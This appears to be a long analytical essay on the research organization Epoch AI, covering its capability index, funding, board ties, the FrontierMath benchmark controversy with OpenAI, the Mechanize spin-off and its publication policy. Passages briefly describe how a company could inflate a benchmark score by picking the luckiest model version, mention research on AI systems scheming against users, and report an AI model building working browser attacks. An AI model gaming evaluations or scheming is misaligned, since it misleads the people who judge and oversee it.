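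Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and its results show a smaller acceleration later that year. Training compute, however, kept growing at its usual rate.

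Since the first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the increase equals about four months of progress at the recent rate.

The ECI is a better measure of progress than compute, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. Nobody knows what score would correspond to an effect on society as large as the industrial revolution's, so the distance to TAI is as uncertain as before.

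### A broader mission

Epoch's mission in 2022 was to clarify when and how TAI would be developed. By June 2025, Sevilla was describing the mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI", which covers the original question and almost any other about where AI is going. Sevilla acknowledged that Epoch changed its focus fairly often to keep up with the field.

Epoch's output also changed, and most of what it now publishes describes the present. Epoch AI (2026) reported that in 2025 it issued 38 short data analyses, 2.7 times as many as in 2024, and 40 newsletters, ten times as many. Reports and papers fell by 30% to 14, although spending rose by 70%. Epoch attributed the shift to a busy audience and a fast-moving industry. These counts don't measure the effort behind each publication, and GATE and *AI in 2030* were both substantial works from that year.

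The forecasts that remain tend to be narrower. One report from autumn 2026 estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once, which would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. It leaves open whether there would be demand for that much work. Epoch has also built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether AI can automate AI research, and found that it can't yet. Both are relevant to how soon TAI might arrive, but neither predicts a date.

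Longer-range forecasts have mostly moved to less formal settings. In a podcast episode on Epoch AI's site, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, the head of data and analysis, extended current trends as far as 2040. One of them said that by then "my forecasting fails".

### Who uses the work

The founders also wanted to help create a field of AI forecasting, and they have done better at that than with their own models. Other forecasters rely on Epoch's numbers even when they reach very different conclusions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years, in a scenario based partly on trend extrapolation, and its forecast of takeoff speed cites Epoch. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the podcast, by contrast, Sevilla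 and Edelman joked that AI people would call them "insane" for "only projecting 10% growth by 2035".

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said his group had used the ECI to estimate the rate of software progress for its next model. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving said his organization often took parameter values from Epoch's reports for an updated analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, a question he called crucial to its AI grantmaking. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said researchers there were applying the method behind the ECI to internal models.

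These three statements are weaker evidence than they look because Epoch collected them in a survey of people who benefit from its work, chose which to print, and published them in a report that asked for donations. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's largest funder. Crox's use of Epoch's data to correct Davidson's model is better evidence, because he was doing his own research. An article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is also better evidence. It presents ECI trends alongside the company's own measurements of how well its models predict text.

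The forecasters still disagree, even though they can now start from the same figures for compute and capability. Each must still judge how capable a transformative system must be and how quickly the economy would respond to it.

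## How independent has Epoch been?

Forecasters who disagree about AI can all start from Epoch's figures only if they all trust those figures. That trust depends partly on who pays for the research and what the researchers want to happen. Epoch gets almost all its donations from one funder. It has also worked for several leading AI companies, and it let one of them decide when to make public that company's role in a project. Epoch has been more independent of causes than of funders and clients, which upset people who had assumed it shared their cause.

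### The funder

On its funding page, Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organization lists donations of $70,000 or more. The grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, add up to about $47.8 million:

| Date | Amount | Purpose, if specific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
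| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | |

The other listed donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied roughly 96% of the money on the list. Its latest grant makes up nearly half of what it has given. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, and at that rate the grant would last about four and a half years. A grant that long gives Epoch some protection, because it doesn't have to please the funder every few months, but no other donor on the list could replace Coefficient Giving.

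In early 2025, Epoch left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and became a separate nonprofit with its own board. This changed who was legally responsible for Epoch but did not make it less dependent on its main funder. In January 2026, Epoch named four directors, all of whom have worked for either Epoch or the funder. Two of them, Sevilla and chief operating officer María de la Lama, are Epoch executives. A third, Davidson, advised Epoch at its launch. He used to work at Open Philanthropy and now researches AI risk at Forethought.

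The fourth director is Ajeya Cotra, who created the biological anchors model. According to her METR staff profile, *Ajeya Cotra*, she led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024 and worked on its AI giving strategy in 2025, the year of the $8.5 million grant. She has since moved to METR, which has also paid Epoch to develop a software engineering benchmark. A board normally oversees executives, but the two executives on Epoch's board can tie any vote against the other two directors.

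These ties don't show that Coefficient Giving has influenced Epoch's findings, and some evidence suggests it hasn't. Epoch's data on compute and algorithms undercut Cotra's forecast, the funder's best-known work on the subject. The funder probably has more influence over what Epoch studies. For example, a $2.7 million grant for tracking data centers commits staff to that subject, whatever they find.

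### Disclosure and investments

Epoch now publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest, but not how much each client paid. Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI, discloses more. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that donations from Anthropic employees' personal holdings made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees' personal holdings made up 6%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves.

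Epoch's published figures allow only a rough guess at its income from clients. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025. The Coefficient Giving grants dated that year come to about $8.6 million and the other listed donations to $1.4 million, which leaves around $350,000 from clients. That seems low for 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Epoch may account for grants differently, in which case clients could have paid much more. The grant dates are also uncertain. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.

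When Epoch considers a partner, one question it asks is whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". Sevilla's otherwise similar list of questions from June 2025 did not include this one. Transluce has a stricter rule and refuses any funding that gives the funder editorial control. Epoch says it cares deeply about being able to say what it believes, but it presents editorial independence as one consideration among several.

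Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organization whose costs and workload grow with the AI industry. But it means that Epoch, which publishes research on chip demand and advises investment firms, profits when investors become more optimistic about AI. Its reports are unlikely to move the price of a large chip company, so the conflict is probably small. Epoch could make that easier to judge by publishing the size of its holdings.

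*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that a charity standing between AI investors and an evaluator doesn't remove the investors' influence. The essay criticizes evaluators such as METR and Transluce rather than Epoch, but it borrows a useful test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Epoch's count of chip shipments probably passes, because others can check the sources and Coefficient Giving has no obvious interest in the answer. The test is harder to pass when an AI company pays for a measurement of its own model.

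### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch uses to test AI models. Most of the problems are secret, because a model trained on a problem and its solution may repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, as Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

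More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, to avoid leaks. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work.

Before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role, but received it only in time for the unveiling of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. The model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

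In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that information had been withheld from contributors. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's co-founder and associate director, apologized. He wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but had not done so systematically and had not named the laboratory. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

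Epoch accepted more of the blame in a later statement, writing that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract required secrecy only about OpenAI's identity and its access to the data. But Besiroglu's explanation made Epoch seem more constrained than it was, since Epoch could have told every contributor the most important fact, that an AI company was the sponsor. That June, Sevilla wrote that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked, which is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's statement that Epoch had not named the company.

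Besiroglu had also written about a "hold-out set" of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, as if it already existed. In the later statement, Epoch said it was still finalizing the set, which would contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

A holdout matters even if OpenAI kept its promise about training. A company could test 20 versions of a model that would each score 25% on average. On 300 problems, luck typically moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best version would score nearly 30%. By choosing that version, the company would gain almost five points without training on any of the problems. Testing the chosen version on new problems would remove that advantage. OpenAI's competitors could not use FrontierMath in this way because they didn't have the answers.

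The critics did not show that OpenAI had altered a result or trained on the problems. After the public release of o3, Epoch tested the model itself and published a lower score than OpenAI had announced. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, Epoch said OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or tested the model on a different subset of the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the public version of o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release. Epoch's publication of the lower score is some of the best evidence of its editorial independence, because the result was awkward for an important client.

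### Company work since FrontierMath

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla also committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results.

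These promises about ownership and access did not cover Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. OpenAI was again the only AI company with access, although Epoch held back 20 of the problems, a much larger share than before. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

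Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* also reports serious errors in the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time it released a corrected version in June, it had addressed errors in 42% of them. There is no sign that the errors favored OpenAI, but secrecy probably made them harder to find, since outsiders can inspect only 12 of the 338 problems. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination, but users then have to trust the organization that runs it.

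Epoch has continued to work for AI companies. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch to evaluate the mathematical abilities of their models, Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*. Epoch's list of engagements for 2026 includes an evaluation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" and two projects with OpenAI. One was an audit of FrontierMath's data, and the other concerned a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer benchmark.

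Open Problems avoids part of the original difficulty because its problems are unsolved, so no company can have an answer key. A computer can check proposed solutions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supported the pilot.

Sevilla has also been wary of testing models before their release. He wrote in 2025 that such testing would help Epoch learn about evaluation, but that confidentiality agreements might stop it from sharing the results. That was a reasonable worry after FrontierMath. Epoch's other work for companies carries a subtler risk, because a client that dislikes a result can take its next project elsewhere. Knowing the client's name helps readers allow for this, but they would also need to know how much the client pays to judge how much Epoch has to lose.

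### Mechanize and the question of a cause

In April 2025, Besiroglu announced that he was starting a company, Mechanize, with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had both been researchers at Epoch. It would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, aiming to enable "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil would stay for about another month. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu had left with three other employees, so at least one more person seems to have joined them.

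Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". Another critic thought the news almost confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of more capable AI. People in the effective altruism movement also complained that donors worried about AI risk had supported the founders' earlier work, and the founders would now speed AI up. One asked whether an organization whose views change should offer to return unspent donations. Epoch's views could have changed before it spent its donations, because in early 2023 it was raising money to cover its work until September 2025.

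Epoch's defenders replied that it had never promised to pursue a safety agenda, and that Barnett in particular had been open about his disagreements with the AI safety community. The grant descriptions mostly support them. Open Philanthropy placed its $6.9 million grant of 2023 within its work on risks from advanced AI, but described the purpose as understanding the pace of AI progress and forecasting its economic effects, work that Epoch did. The critics' complaint about appearances is stronger, because Epoch had raised money and recruited on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could easily assume it shared their concerns.

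Coefficient Giving had the most reason to feel misled, but it made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, a year and a half after the Mechanize announcement. Although it may still dislike Mechanize, it evidently thinks Epoch's research is worth funding.

Sevilla joined the discussion at the time, saying he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and AI risk, and had become more skeptical of the risk as he learned more. On Twitter he put the chance of AI being bad for humans overall at 15%. He was more worried about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent AI takeover, and on balance he wanted faster development. He stressed that these were his own views and that, to work out what would happen, Epoch needed staff who disagreed with one another.

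There is some evidence of that variety. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization whose research includes whether AI systems scheme against their users. Epoch's 2026 team page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* as a research adviser, despite his disagreements with Sevilla.

Epoch's policy is to take no position on whether AI progress is good, not to lobby, and not to make policy recommendations. It will explain a policy's consequences, such as how many developers a compute threshold would affect. Its staff can express opinions in public, and Sevilla, its director, has opposed export controls on AI technology, a subject on which governments might well consult Epoch's data. Readers can reasonably look harder for bias as a result, though it is better to know the director's views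 than to have to guess them.

The policy allows Epoch to do work that speeds up AI if the work's main purpose is to improve public understanding. Epoch's justification is that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions. When Epoch AI posted Sevilla's explanation on LessWrong, one reader called Mechanize a counterexample because its founders knew far more about AI than most people and had still, in the reader's view, made a terrible decision. That example would persuade only someone who already thinks Mechanize is harmful, but it does show a limit of the argument, since people with the same information can want different things.

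### Publishing the trends

The worry that Epoch's research might accelerate AI dates back to the organization's founding. In the comments on the 2022 announcement, a reader asked how Epoch decided what to publish. The reader wrote that research on the future of AI could help people prepare, but could also make them more excited about building bigger models. The announcement linked to an Economist article on Epoch's work titled "The blessings of scale".

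Sevilla agreed that researchers should think about harm, but thought the AI safety community had become too secretive. He argued that talking about scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to invest, while people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates.

He also described an internal procedure in which Epoch's staff announced when they intended to publish something and anyone could object. If they concluded after discussion that the harm outweighed the benefit, they did not publish it. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately.

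Epoch said at the time that there had been three in-depth discussions of particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But in at least three other cases, staff had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The procedure therefore seems to have worked mostly through early self-censorship, which outsiders can't assess.

Sevilla's argument about incentives still looks right for compute trends, because AI companies know their own spending and results better than Epoch does. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because a company can use a good test repeatedly while developing a model. Epoch now accepts that many of its projects, including FrontierMath, may help advance AI. It also does paid research for investors, including a study of scaling trends for Sequoia Capital, so investors as well as AI companies might now act on its findings.

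Epoch AI now commits to publishing all its research by default. Elsewhere it describes exceptions, mainly for clients such as governments that consult it on sensitive subjects. Its public commitments don't mention the old objection procedure, though publishing by default still leaves room for one. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues publicized a test in which a freely downloadable AI model built working attacks on a popular web browser. Software makers can learn from this that they need to deliver fixes faster, but attackers can also learn that the approach works.
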